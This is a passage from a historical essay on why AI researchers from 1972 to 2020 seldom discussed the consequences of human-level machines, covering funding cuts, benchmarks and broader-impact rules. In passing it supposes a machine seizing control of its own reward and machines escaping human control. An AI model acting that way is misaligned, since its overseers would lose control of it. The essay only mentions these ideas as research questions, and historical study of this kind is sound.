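Powell argues that the participants at Serbelloni were disingenuous when they said 1972 was too early to take up the question. In her view, they wanted to protect their funding and had great faith in what AI would one day do.

Her best evidence about funding concerns Michie. In April 1971 he described the planned meeting entirely in terms of threats, including unemployment, military dangers and damage to people's intellectual self-image. He then learned that a government-backed review by the mathematician James Lighthill would direct money away from his work, and in February 1972 he wrote that Lighthill should either "be for us" or "get with it". By June 1972 the meeting's terms of reference included good applications as well as bad, and Green's outline gave the two about equal space.

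The timing fits, and Powell claims only that the Lighthill report might have influenced Michie's priorities. The explanation is harder to extend to the others, most of whom worked in the United States, where Lighthill had no say over grants. Powell mentions that government money for basic research was becoming scarce there too, but she quotes no American participant who connected this with the timing of the debate. Balfour, a banker with no research grant to protect, also doubted that the time was right. Michie wanted to continue more than any of them, although his funding was in the most obvious danger.

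In his letter to Michie, McCarthy speculated freely about machines more intelligent than people and said that policy could wait, which is a consistent position. Powell also sees a contradiction in McCarthy because he called it "too early to speculate" and then speculated. But that phrase doesn't match his position in the letter, and she takes it from Boden's book, where it appears on the same page as the mistaken claim that he stayed away.

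The letter gives much better support to the other half of Powell's thesis, that faith in AI made researchers willing to wait. McCarthy said outright that AI would help people understand the consequences of their policies. He believed this, so giving it as a reason to wait does not make him insincere. To show insincerity, Powell would need someone who privately thought the matter urgent but publicly called it premature. Michie's selective account in *Nature* comes closest, but in it he described the meeting as an early stage of a study that would take years.

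He asked for £4,000 to carry out that study over two years with the same group and some outside witnesses, although Balfour warned him that there "seemed rather little support" among the others. He then tried to hold a second meeting at Spetsai in Greece in 1974, 1975 and 1976, but each time he failed to find the money and the participants. By then he was looking outside the field, and he invited Michael Hurst, who taught history and politics at Oxford, and the Labour politician Shirley Williams. He also separated the meeting from his regular workshop on machine intelligence. He proposed an undergraduate course at Edinburgh on the social aspects of AI, with the paper by Firschein and colleagues as the only preliminary reading.

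Lack of money cannot fully explain why the second meeting never took place, because Balfour's letters also point to a lack of interest among the researchers. People who believed it was too early to act, but not too early to think, had good reason to support a slow and fairly inexpensive study, yet most of the Serbelloni group did not support one. In 1972 they had also made no commitment to further work and named no date or technical advance that would require them to return to the subject, so they could keep postponing it indefinitely without admitting to a change of plan.

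### Weizenbaum and his reviewers

In the 1960s, Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning a person's typed remarks into questions. He was disturbed when people treated one of his programs as an empathic companion, and according to a review by the geneticist Joshua Lederberg (1976), this moved him to write *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). In it he condemned AI researchers, whom he called the "artificial intelligentsia", for failing to question their effect on humanity.

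Weizenbaum thought the main cause was a way of seeing the world. In *A Response to John McCarthy* (1976), his reply to a hostile review, he said his main point was that no single perspective is enough to understand the world, whether it comes from science, religion, politics or the computer. To explain his objection to psychotherapy by computer, he wrote that surgeons must keep a psychological distance from patients in order to cut into them, and that after many years many of them come to see everyone, including themselves, as objects. He added that similar remarks apply to other professions. If AI research is one of them, his colleagues had learned to see only the technical side of their work, and were not hiding doubts or waiting for better evidence. But he also wrote that scientists who "prattle on" about knowledge for its own sake exploit the slogan for selfish ends.

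The Serbelloni meeting supports only part of this diagnosis. The participants readily named moral and political dangers, including some that worried Weizenbaum himself. But they did then turn these dangers into forecasts and technical projects, although Gregory had argued that such questions could not be settled with numbers.

Weizenbaum's objection did not depend on how soon machines would become intelligent, so McCarthy's reasons for waiting did not answer it. Weizenbaum saw no way to put a limit on the intelligence a computer could in principle attain. But he argued that a computer would learn from different experiences than people do, and so would always remain alien to some human concerns. He concluded that some tasks, including psychotherapy, should stay with people however capable machines became. This claim was narrower than the question of what would happen if machines surpassed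 people, but researchers could have debated it without waiting.

In *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*, McCarthy (1976) denied that a machine must be alien because its experience differs from a human's. He pointed out that people who can neither see nor hear develop views of the world surprisingly like everyone else's. He again preferred to delay work on the computer psychotherapist, calling it premature until scientists understood mental processes better.

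McCarthy was more worried that critics would gain the power to stop research. He thought that the "technology assessment" movement was wrong to seek the power to approve scientific work, and that Weizenbaum was helping it. He quoted the passage about scientists who prattle, then asked whether they did not have some reason to fear what might happen if Senator Kennedy read it. He also defended the Defense Department, which sponsored the speech-recognition research that Weizenbaum expected governments to use for surveillance. These remarks are more direct evidence of a political motive than anything Powell quotes from 1972, although they show McCarthy openly defending research rather than concealing a worry of his own.

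McCarthy challenged Weizenbaum to debate him at MIT and proposed a list of questions, including whether science had become a slow-acting poison and whether it was immoral to try to write a program that gave psychiatric treatment. None of the questions was about what would follow if machines became more intelligent than people, the subject of McCarthy's letter to Michie four years earlier.

Benjamin Kuipers, who worked in MIT's AI laboratory, was more sympathetic in *Some thoughts on Joe Weizenbaum's book* (1976). He found some of the accusations against his field shrill, so he restated the concerns more calmly. He agreed that a computer would make a poor judge or psychiatrist because it would share too little culture with the people it dealt with, but he considered this a technical judgement and not a moral one. He also accepted that computers could act more independently and unexpectedly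 than other machines, so he wanted it to be emphatically clear that a human being was responsible for anything a machine did.

Kuipers did not share Weizenbaum's fear that hackers with no grasp of theory would produce intelligent programs. He thought it exceedingly unlikely that anyone could solve such hard problems without a deep theory, and McCarthy had relied on much the same assumption in 1972. Lederberg, who had helped develop a program for analysing chemical compounds, did not make this assumption. He found it hard to see how people could write in detail the programs that some of the more complex problems would need. He wanted programs to grow by themselves from a human starting point, and recognised that people might then solve problems without understanding the solutions. He advised against trusting such a program merely because its designers had been clever, and said that only experience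 could validate it. Wiener had already noted a limit to validation by experience, since nobody can test a missile-launching machine on real nuclear wars.

Lederberg also wrote that researchers in the 1950s had wrongly predicted fluent machine translation and master-level chess, and that "the wiser among us should have learned" not to make forecasts about tasks for which they had new tools but no real insight. This was sensible advice about what to promise, but a researcher who applied it strictly would also have avoided asking what human-level machines might do.

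Other reviewers saw some value in the challenge. Buchanan (1976) suggested in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason* that even readers who learned nothing new about computers could use the book to sharpen their moral criteria. Michie was less receptive, writing in a review quoted by Powell that a scientist who believed reason and technology to be, on balance, forces for good would react against "Weizenbaum's demagogy". Yet he had circulated Weizenbaum's earlier article at Serbelloni, and Powell points out that the two men shared several worries, including programs that nobody understands and the harm computers might do to people's self-image. Michie was still trying to arrange the meeting at Spetsai in the year he published the review.

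## 1966 to 1993: funding collapses and the fear of overpromising

AI researchers lost funding several times between 1966 and the early 1990s. One explanation for why they seldom discussed the consequences of human-level machines is that these cuts made them afraid to overpromise. But broken promises did not cause every cut, and researchers had hardly begun to discuss those consequences before the cuts started.

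### Cuts from 1966 to 1974

Machine translation lost its funding first. In 1954 Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a program that translated 49 selected Russian sentences with a vocabulary of 250 words, and American agencies that wanted to read Soviet documents paid for more such work. The Defense Department, the National Science Foundation and the CIA later sponsored the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to check on progress. In 1966 it reported that machines translated more slowly, less accurately and at greater cost than people. The government had spent about $20 million by then, and American funding for machine translation largely stopped after the report.

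In Britain, the Science Research Council asked the applied mathematician James Lighthill to review AI, and he reported in 1973. The historian Thomas Haigh writes in his Communications of the ACM column *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (2023) that the council wanted the report to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh. Lighthill approved of work on industrial automation and of computer studies of the brain, but he opposed funding research that claimed to unite the two in a new science of machine intelligence. He also argued that AI's methods worked on toy problems but failed on real ones, where the number of possibilities to search grows explosively.

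Haigh draws on another historian, Jon Agar, to explain why Lighthill's attack worked. Researchers had presented narrow programs as steps towards general intelligence, which let them make vast promises but also let a critic deny the connection. Lighthill's report therefore gave British researchers a reason to describe their work narrowly. A factory robot was a respectable project as long as nobody presented it as a step towards a thinking machine.

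The American cuts had several causes. The Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) reportedly spent more on AI in the 1960s than the rest of the world combined, most of it at MIT and Stanford. It funded well-connected groups without competitive review or demands for particular results. In 1973 Congress barred the agency from funding work not directly related to military needs. Legislators did this because they worried, during the Vietnam War, that the military had too much power over university research, not because they had judged AI a failure.

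Disappointment mattered more in speech recognition. DARPA expected a system that could obey a pilot's spoken commands, but researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built one that understood English only if the speaker used words in a particular order. In 1974, DARPA cancelled the contract, which was worth $3 million a year. Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher, told the writer Daniel Crevier that people at DARPA spoke of teaching some researchers a lesson by cutting their contracts to almost nothing.

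Haigh denies that any of this amounted to a winter. He counted the members of SIGART, the AI special interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main American computing society. The group had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by the middle of 1978. The society as a whole grew by less than 50 per cent between 1969 and 1978. Nearly 1,000 people registered for the field's international conference in 1977.

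Joining an interest group costs little, so these figures are a better measure of interest in AI than of its funding. But they show that the field was not shrinking. Haigh thinks the cuts hurt a few famous laboratories most, and that people from those laboratories gave the keynote speeches and wrote the memoirs. AI researchers could therefore remember the period as a winter even though most of them had not lived through one. That is enough to support an explanation based on memory, but the explanation still has to account for the thousands of newcomers who had lost nothing themselves.

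### The expert-systems boom and the Austin panel

Money returned in the early 1980s with expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. A "knowledge engineer" interviewed a specialist, wrote rules, ran them on test cases and traced each mistake to the rule that caused it. Haigh's 2024 Communications of the ACM column *How the AI Boom Went Bust* describes the best-known example, XCON. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon designed it to work out how to assemble the computers that customers ordered from the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). The first version had 480 rules. DEC boasted that XCON and a related system saved more than $40 million a year.

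Governments also funded AI. Japan set aside $850 million for its Fifth Generation project, whose goals included computers that could converse in ordinary language. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, the leading promoter of expert systems, campaigned for an American response. DARPA began its Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983 and had spent $100 million on it by 1985. The agency promised Congress military applications, including self-driving vehicles.

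In 1984 the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) held a panel in Austin, Texas, on whether the AI boom would end badly. The transcript appeared the next year as McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues (1985), *The Dark Ages of AI*. Drew McDermott of Yale introduced the panel and warned of a coming AI winter, which John McDermott, the designer of XCON, doubted. Later accounts often misattribute this warning, and some credit Marvin Minsky, who was not on the panel.

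Drew McDermott asked the audience to imagine that within five years the self-driving vehicles failed, Japan abandoned its project, every start-up collapsed and funders turned against the whole field. In this scenario, "everybody hurriedly changes the names of their research projects to something else." He said some people already called this the "AI Winter", after the nuclear winter that scientists feared would follow an atomic war. He thought such a collapse unlikely, but wanted researchers to prevent it by "disciplining ourselves and educating the public".

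Roger Schank, also of Yale, worried about large companies and cared little about what the newspapers printed. The companies were setting up AI groups whose members had sometimes read only one book on the subject. He feared that when these groups disappointed, company presidents would complain to officials at the level of the Secretary of Defense. He also thought researchers were deserting science for products. Ten years earlier a colleague, Eugene Charniak, had told him he was promising too much, and Schank had answered that he could do it all in ten years. In Austin he admitted that he had not, and that he might not manage it in fifty.

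The other panellists were calmer. John McDermott thought that people with false expectations would simply become better informed, and said that he often described a grander role for a program than his customers did. B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University expected at worst an "AI dusk". Ron Ohlander of DARPA expected many failures but enough successes to keep the money coming. When someone in the audience asked about the speech research of the 1970s, Ohlander said he had not been there but had heard that it was sacrificed to newer projects and that most of the AI programme had survived. He put the chances of a repetition at "nil".

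Only Mitchell Waldrop, a journalist at *Science*, asked the researchers to discuss consequences. He had just attended a seminar at which members of the public tried to write a "human impact statement" for AI. They feared that computers would spy on them, take their jobs and reduce them to cogs in a machine. Waldrop suggested that the field "get out in front of this Frankenstein issue" and take a position, as people expected physicists to do on arms control. No other speaker took this up, and the audience asked about funding, training and the press. None of the fears Waldrop listed concerned machines more intelligent than people, so even if the researchers had discussed them, they might never have reached that subject.

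### The collapse from 1987

Most of Drew McDermott's scenario came true, some of it within the five years he had given. At the end of 1987 DARPA abandoned the self-driving vehicle. Jack Schwarz, who took charge of its computing office that year, dismissed expert systems as "clever programming" and cut the AI budget severely. General budget cuts under President Reagan also contributed. Lisp machines, expensive computers designed to run AI researchers' preferred programming language, had been an industry worth about half a billion dollars. Their market collapsed in 1987 because ordinary workstations had become good enough.

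Companies also discovered that they needed skilled staff to maintain expert systems, the programs meant to replace human experts. Haigh reports that by 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems, a team few other firms could afford. Japan ended the Fifth Generation project in 1992 without reaching its original goals. Haigh considers this downturn the real AI winter and thinks it lasted two decades. By 2010, books mentioned artificial intelligence less than a third as often as they had at the peak.

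### Dropping the name

Some people had started renaming their projects before the collapse. An employee of a very large company told the Austin panel that its four-person AI group had moved from "expert systems" to "knowledge systems" and was "trying to drop the term 'AI'" to manage expectations. Schank encouraged this because he thought such groups were doing useful programming that was not AI, and he wanted to keep the name for research on intelligence.

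Haigh writes that in the 1980s promoters often offered "expert systems" as a less controversial alternative to "artificial intelligence". Within a few years people were looking for a replacement for that name too. After the collapse, researchers also began avoiding the term "artificial intelligence". John Markoff wrote in the *New York Times* in 2005 that at the field's low point some computer scientists and software engineers avoided it for fear of looking like "wild-eyed dreamers". This is the most direct evidence of a motive, though it is a journalist's summary written years later.

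Other researchers avoided the name "artificial intelligence" for reasons that had little to do with fear. People who worked on neural networks called their subject machine learning or pattern recognition because, as Haigh explains, "artificial intelligence" had come to mean programs that manipulate symbols by rules, which left their work outside the field. In a leading textbook of 1983, Elaine Rich dismissed the neural approach in two sentences. In a later column, *Between the Booms* (2024), Haigh calls AI "a fuzzy term" that people have always used for marketing, and people who adopt a name to sell their work can easily drop it when it stops helping.

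A new name could still affect what researchers wrote. Readers of a paper on artificial intelligence may reasonably ask where the work is leading, while readers of a paper on pattern recognition expect to learn how well the program recognises patterns. A researcher who relabelled their work to get a grant might therefore have lost an occasion to discuss human-level machines without deciding to avoid the subject.

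### How broken promises could lead to silence

The argument that the winters silenced researchers has five steps:

1. Researchers promised more than they could deliver, and funders punished them for it.
2. Funders did not punish excessive caution, so caution became the safer mistake.
3. Anyone who discusses the consequences of success has to suppose that the field succeeds.
4. After so many failures, supposing success sounded like another promise.
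5. Careful researchers therefore avoided the consequences along with the promises.

There is good evidence that funders sometimes punished broken promises, as with the 1974 speech contract and the AI budget after 1987. The evidence is weaker for the 1973 law, which had another purpose, and for Lighthill's report if the council had already decided what to cut. Researchers did learn to be wary of forecasts. Joshua Lederberg recommended this caution in 1976, and Drew McDermott gave much the same advice when he called for discipline in 1984.

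Caution was probably no safer than overpromising. AI had few products to sell in its first decades, so the field depended, Haigh argues, on persuading rich sponsors that spectacular success was close. Moravec recalled that researchers who had promised DARPA too much felt unable to promise less in their next proposal, so they promised more. An applicant who promised less might have received nothing. Caution probably became the better policy only after a funding collapse had made sponsors suspicious, and it may have stopped being better once sponsors were competing to spend money again.

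As a matter of logic, discussing the consequences of success means supposing that success happens, but people can do that without predicting it, just as they plan for fires without forecasting one.

The claim that funders and colleagues would have heard such a supposition as a promise is an inference, but it has some indirect support. Technology's Stories, an online publication on the history of technology, notes that Herbert Simon and Allen Newell presented their 1950s forecasts to the Operations Research Society of America, which had deep ties to the military. ARPA later became the main funder of AI, so a sponsor had some reason to hear a forecast as an offer. In Austin, an audience member complained that press articles on "machines that can think" raised expectations and could feed a cycle of boom and bust.

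Neither case involves a researcher who decided against writing about consequences. Evidence of such a decision would be something like a letter in which a colleague advised against publication, or a memoir in which a researcher admitted to leaving out a worry because it would have sounded like hype. None of the speakers in Austin said they ignored Waldrop for fear of sounding like hype, and they may have just been more interested in their budgets.

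### Silence before the cuts, promises after them

The most serious problem with this explanation is that the silence began before the funding collapses, which may have prolonged it but cannot have started it. Simon and Minsky were already neglecting the subject before any collapse had happened, and the ALPAC report of 1966 damaged machine translation, not their laboratories. The researchers at Lake Como postponed the subject in June 1972, before Lighthill reported and before Congress restricted ARPA. Michie was already worried about his funding, but John McCarthy's letter does not mention any fear of making promises.

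Researchers also soon went back to making promises. Within ten years of the cuts of the mid-1970s, Feigenbaum was calling for "a kind of space shuttle program for the knowledge systems of the future". Drew McDermott thought the unease in 1984 was greatest among people who had been in AI for more than about four years, which suggests that veterans remembered the cuts. But researchers still advertised what the field would do. Someone who avoids talking about success for fear of sounding like a salesman should avoid discussing its benefits as well as its dangers, and many researchers were happy to describe the benefits.

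The consequences of AI did receive some attention during the boom. In 1983 Trappl and Vasko assembled papers on the impacts of AI for the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, near Vienna, with contributions on education, human self-understanding and jobs. One contributor was Nils Nilsson, a leading researcher at SRI (formerly the Stanford Research Institute) who had written a standard textbook. In June 1984, two months before the Austin panel, Nilsson argued in *Artificial Intelligence, Employment, and Income* that AI would drastically reduce the need for human toil. He thought people should welcome this, since most would rather do something other than their present jobs. He gave an economic and a psychological reason why they feared it instead, and discussed how to move to an economy in which machines did much of the work.

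Nilsson's 1984 article in *AI Magazine*, the AAAI's own publication, supposed that AI would achieve a great deal of success. It drew a reply there about pollution and scarce minerals, as it might have in any ordinary debate. Nilsson later became a professor at Stanford, so the article evidently did not ruin him. A defender of the winter explanation could fairly answer that 1984 was near the height of the boom, when supposing success carried little risk. But if fear of promising was the main obstacle, researchers should have used the boom to ask what would happen when machines surpassed people at everything. There is little sign that they did, whereas jobs and income were a subject they already knew how to discuss.

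It is also hard to tell whether researchers became more cautious out of fear or because they had honestly changed their minds. In the 1970s, computer scientists learned to measure how the difficulty of a problem grows with its size, and Haigh notes that many central problems in AI turned out to be of a kind that no known method always solves quickly. Researchers who learned this had good reason to expect slower progress, whatever their sponsors thought. When Schank told the Austin audience that his ten-year plan might take more than fifty years, he was reporting what he had learned about the problems. He still stated the goal openly, reminding them that "AI means that you are going to make machines intelligent."

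Comparing places where funding did not collapse could help separate the two. Haigh reports that AI funding and publications in South Korea rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s. If South Korean researchers wrote as little about human-level machines as Americans did, fear of another winter would look less important, although the South Koreans may have picked up their habits from American journals and textbooks.

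Fear of another winter does seem to have affected how the field described its future. In *Whither AI*, Grosz (2005) recalls "continuing concern" about a winter while she was president of the AAAI, from 1993 to 1995. The association wanted to show that AI could address important intellectual problems, and to predict realistically what it could contribute to technology over the coming decade. After so many failed forecasts, this was a sensible way to talk to sponsors, and it helps to explain why researchers became reluctant to discuss dates or the ultimate goal. Because the predictions covered only a decade, a researcher who thought human-level machines were fifty years away had no need to mention them.

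## 1986 to 2022: benchmarks and what papers left out

From the mid-1980s, AI researchers increasingly competed for the best score on shared tasks. These scores measured how well a program did its task, not what might follow if programs did such tasks very well. Benchmarks may help explain why researchers seldom wrote about the consequences of human-level machines, because such writing could not raise a score, and grants and publication increasingly depended on scores.

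### Pierce's complaint

John Pierce, an executive at Bell Laboratories who had led the ALPAC review of machine translation, criticized speech recognition in a 1969 letter to the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America*. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) quotes his remark that "to sell suckers, one uses deceit and offers glamor" and his view that the subject attracted money much as schemes for extracting gold from the sea did.

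Pierce also complained that the typical researcher built an elaborate system that did very little or failed in some obscure way, so nobody learned anything definite from it. He thought a machine could transcribe any speaker only if its intelligence and knowledge of language were comparable to a native speaker's. If he was right, anyone who promised such a machine was promising something close to human-level AI.

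Mark Liberman, a former head of linguistics at Bell Labs, blames Pierce's attacks for a gap in American funding of speech recognition and machine translation, which he dates from 1975 to 1986. Pierce was probably not the only cause, since Congress had restricted DARPA in 1973.

According to a DARPA-commissioned history that Koch and Peterson quote, the agency's program managers in the 1980s sometimes lacked the expertise to assess what they were funding. The researchers kept a code of silence about one another's failures, so a manager had to judge the work by the speaker's nervousness and perspiration, or by the faces of the other grantees.

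In 1985 a program manager, Allen Sears, proposed a contest instead. Koch and Peterson credit him with the idea and his colleague Charles Wayne with running the first contest in 1987. Liberman credits Wayne with both the idea and the return of funding. All three agree that the purpose was to let an official with a small budget see what the money had bought. Researchers could no longer win a grant just by making their work sound exciting.

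Liberman named this way of working the Common Task Framework. The statistician Donoho adopted the name in *50 Years of Data Science* (2017). He calls the method "crucial but unappreciated" and thinks it drove the success of predictive modelling, the branch of statistics and machine learning that judges methods by how well they predict.

### How a contest worked

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) divides a benchmark into a problem, a dataset in two parts, a measure of success and a public ranking. A speech contest went roughly as follows:

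1. Every group received the same recordings, together with correct transcripts, and used them to develop a program.
2. The organisers kept back other recordings that no group had used. A program that had merely memorised the first set would fail on these.
3. Each program transcribed the new recordings, and a neutral scorer compared its output with the correct words.
4. The scorer ranked the programs. The winner got the grant, but every group had to share its methods.

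The usual measure in speech recognition is the word error rate, which is the number of words a program got wrong, left out or inserted, divided by the number of words the speaker said. Suppose a speaker says "show all ships in the Pacific" and the program writes "show ships in the specific ocean". The program has left out "all", replaced "Pacific" with "specific" and inserted "ocean", so it has made three errors in six words, a rate of 50 per cent.

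The first contest had two entrants. Raj Reddy's team at Carnegie Mellon University wrote a program that followed rules about language. The company BBN Technologies entered a hidden Markov model, a statistical program that learned from recordings which sounds and words were likely to follow one another. BBN's program won narrowly, though linguists had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering". Five more teams joined the following year, and the statistical approach won easily. Researchers had argued about the two approaches for years, and the second win settled the argument for speech.

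One researcher complained that being tested was like being back in first grade. But according to Liberman, people who had objected to two tests a year were soon testing their own programs every hour, and groups without funding asked to take part.

The word error rate is a crude measure. Missing the word "not" counts the same as missing "the", although it can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Anyone who tuned a program to such a score faced, in a small and harmless form, the problem of Norbert Wiener's bottle factory. The score also doesn't depend on what the program is for, so a speech recogniser that takes dictation from a disabled person gets the same score as an equally accurate one that monitors telephone calls.

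### From speech to ImageNet

The contests spread to the search and analysis of text and then to computer vision. David Aha, a graduate student, put a collection of datasets online for anyone to download. In the early 1990s, researchers at Bell Labs released MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits that many people used to try out new methods. Conferences began to host contests without government help, and companies began sponsoring them. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, describes how ranking programs by their results on held-out data became central to the field for decades.

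This changed what counted as a good paper. Koch and Peterson report that the main machine-learning conferences eventually required a record score instead of theoretical novelty, though a record score alone did not guarantee acceptance.

The best-known contest, which ran from 2010 to 2017, used ImageNet, a collection of images in which workers recruited online had labelled the objects. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet beat every other entrant by more than ten percentage points. Its design closely resembled that of a network from 1989, but it had about 60 million adjustable numbers, compared with about 10,000 in the older one, and its makers trained it on graphics chips built for video games. Neural networks had been out of favour, partly because they were difficult to train, but within a year of AlexNet's win, research on them was growing very quickly.

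In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the machine-learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls "a lot of stigma around deep learning" and thinks researchers might have taken many more years to accept it without striking results on a benchmark everyone understood. Benchmarks could help an unpopular idea because a low opinion of a method cannot change its score, but they could only help ideas that could be scored.

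### One standard of merit

Koch and Peterson argue that scientists in most fields judge one another's work slowly, through peer review and citation, and weigh several qualities, such as accuracy, simplicity and how much a theory explains. A benchmark replaces these with one number that anyone can check at once. In AI that number was predictive accuracy, and researchers who could publish by raising it had little reason to try anything that might lower it. The safest choice was to improve the best existing method slightly.

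They rely on 45 interviews with researchers, officials and executives, archives, and 90,000 papers that appeared at 14 leading venues between 1993 and 2018. They searched the papers for words associated with five approaches to AI and estimated how quickly researchers published on each. Work on neural networks began to grow rapidly in 2013, while output on the other approaches stayed roughly level and so shrank as a share of the fast-growing field. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, a retitled version of the study, adds that the growth of neural networks and the reliance on benchmarks reinforced each other. Benchmarks favoured large neural networks, and reviewers had little besides the scores to judge these networks by, because nobody could explain how they reached their answers.

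The publication figures show that researchers narrowed their methods, but not why. Neural networks would probably have attracted more researchers after 2012 under almost any system, because they worked better. The interviews connect the narrowing to benchmarks more directly. A scientist at Apple, for instance, said that adding data and computing power guaranteed at least some improvement in scores, while an intellectual breakthrough was unpredictable.

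Koch and Peterson also say that accuracy became the single standard quite late. In their account, it mattered most in the 1990s and 2000s but was not everything. Pat Langley, the first editor of the field's first journal, asked for theoretical and psychological evaluation as well as test results, and authors often plotted how much data a program needed to reach a given accuracy. Reviewers in those years had several standards, but all of them concerned how well a method worked or how well people understood it. The field therefore already lacked a standard for effects on people before accuracy became its single standard.

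They also argue that contests changed the job of an AI researcher. In their account, researchers previously had no agreed way to show progress, so they made large claims about small demonstrations. Afterwards an AI researcher was an engineer who improved results on a particular task, and no longer had to present the work as a step towards a thinking machine. This removed a good deal of hype but, like dropping the name "artificial intelligence", it also removed an occasion to ask where the work was leading.

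### A question without a test set

We can extend Koch and Peterson's argument about neglected methods to neglected questions. To make a benchmark, somebody has to collect examples with known answers and hold some back for testing. Nobody could do this for the consequences of human-level AI, because nobody had built a human-level machine. A paper on the subject therefore could not show better results than earlier work. Reviewers who expected such results would reject it, and a student who needed publications to get a job would choose another topic. Reviewers and students could neglect the subject just by following the usual rules for getting a paper accepted, even if they didn't think it foolish or worry about another AI winter.

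This reasoning is plausible for informal discussion of the future but less convincing for mathematical work, because the same conferences published theory, which needs no test set. In 1984 Leslie Valiant defined what it means for a program to learn something that is probably approximately correct, and other researchers spent years proving theorems about it. Somebody could have treated John McCarthy's 1972 problem the same way, by defining a machine that can seize control of its own reward and working out when it would do so. Benchmarks did not prevent this, but it required a researcher who thought the problem worth defining.

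The lack of a test set also cannot explain why authors left out even a sentence about the consequences of human-level machines. Conference papers are short, but one sentence would have taken little space from the results.

### What highly cited papers mention

In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2021), Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues counted what papers did mention. They took the 100 most cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS (Neural Information Processing Systems) and ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning), in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They chose highly cited papers because other researchers imitate them.

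Six researchers with backgrounds ranging from machine learning to philosophy read the abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion of each paper, more than 3,500 sentences in all. In each sentence they noted every quality the authors presented as desirable. They began with a short list of ethical principles and user rights and added other values as they found them. They also graded each paper on how well it connected the work to a social need and how fully it discussed possible harm. Two people independently read 40 per cent of the papers. Their grades on these two scales agreed substantially, but they agreed only moderately on which values a paper contained.

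Performance appeared as a value in 96 of the 100 papers. Generalisation, meaning how well a program handles new data, appeared in 89, and efficiency in 84. None of the papers mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons. The grades for society and harm were as follows:

| What the paper did | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Did not mention any need of society | 68% |
| Named a need but did not justify the connection | 17% |
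| Justified the connection to some extent | 11% |
| Justified the connection rigorously | 4% |
| Did not mention possible harm | 98% |
| Mentioned possible harm without discussing it | 1% |
| Discussed possible harm | 1% |

The 98 per cent figure covers harm of every kind, including surveillance and lost jobs. Both were often in the news by 2018 and 2019, and nobody would have looked foolish for mentioning them. This makes habit a more likely explanation than embarrassment for why papers left harms out.

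About two-thirds of these papers did not mention any need of society, and Birhane and colleagues found that authors usually justified their projects by the needs of other machine-learning researchers. One would expect this from people writing for reviewers interested in results. It is harder to explain as an effort to protect careers and budgets, since researchers with that aim should have advertised the good their work would do.

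The sample is limited to highly cited papers, which often present general methods, such as a faster way to train any network. Their authors may reasonably leave it to others to discuss the uses. Ordinary papers on face recognition or medical diagnosis might include more of this discussion. Birhane and colleagues also did not compare papers that used benchmarks with papers that did not, so their figures show a habit but not its cause. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) argues that the emphasis on performance perpetuates itself, because each set of papers influences what the next researchers try to do. This could sustain the habit for a long time, whatever first caused it.

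### Asking authors about harm

If authors omitted harms because reviewers did not ask about them, reviewers could change this by asking, as *It's Time to Do Something* (Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues, 2021) proposed. The piece, which was the source of the complaint about rose-coloured glasses, first appeared in 2018, according to *Communications of the ACM*. Hecht, Wilcox and their colleagues belonged to the Future of Computing Academy, a group within the Association for Computing Machinery.

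They wanted reviewers to insist that papers and grant proposals consider "all reasonable broader impacts, both positive and negative". As a first test of what was reasonable, they suggested that authors address any relevant harm that had received significant media coverage. They did not want conferences to reject a sound paper because it might do more harm than good. But they thought funding agencies should be very critical of proposals for such work, and that a researcher who kept choosing antisocial projects should find it harder to get a job or a promotion.

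The obvious objection was that nobody can predict how people will use a technology. Hecht and colleagues replied that authors already predicted uses when they described benefits, so they could hardly refuse to predict harms. They added that many harms were easy to foresee, such as the effect of driverless vehicles on drivers' jobs.

This is a good reply for near-term harms, but it works less well for human-level AI. An author who claims that a program will help doctors should also consider how it might hurt patients, but authors who claim nothing about human-level machines have made no prediction that needs balancing. The proposal's examples, including low pay for online piecework and the electricity that blockchains consume, also concern existing technology. The media test might have required authors to discuss machines escaping human control, since newspapers covered that too, but the proposal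 does not draw this conclusion.

Hecht and colleagues also wrote that in many areas of computer science a paper, proposal or press release rarely appeared without some claim to benefit society. This differs from Birhane and colleagues' count, but Hecht and colleagues were describing a much wider range of writing than the most cited machine-learning papers, and researchers usually have to say in grant proposals what the money is for. Researchers may well have advertised benefits to funders and the press while writing about little except results for one another.

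### The NeurIPS rule of 2020

NeurIPS tried something similar in 2020. The organisers required every author to include a section on the broader impact of the work, "including possible societal consequences—both positive and negative". Authors who thought the question did not apply to their work could say so.

The requirement was weakly enforced. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) reports that reviewers checked whether the section was adequate but could not reject a paper for that section alone. They could also flag a paper for ethical concerns, and flagged papers with strong technical reviews went to a group of ethics advisers. Only 13 papers reached the advisers. The conference rejected four of these and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the section or removed a problematic dataset.

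*AI Ethics Statements* (2021) presents a dataset of all 1,898 statements. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) analyzes a sample of 300 more closely. It records which effects the statement writers expected, how specific and certain they were, and what they recommended. The effects included bias, privacy, jobs and damage to the environment.

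The rule created a rough natural experiment. Almost none of the highly cited papers of 2018 and 2019 mentioned harm, but a year later hundreds of authors at one of the same conferences were writing about privacy and bias. They had evidently been able to do so before but had lacked a reason. This supports the view that publication rules kept near-term harms out of papers, though the comparison is inexact because it sets a small group of highly cited papers against every paper at a conference.

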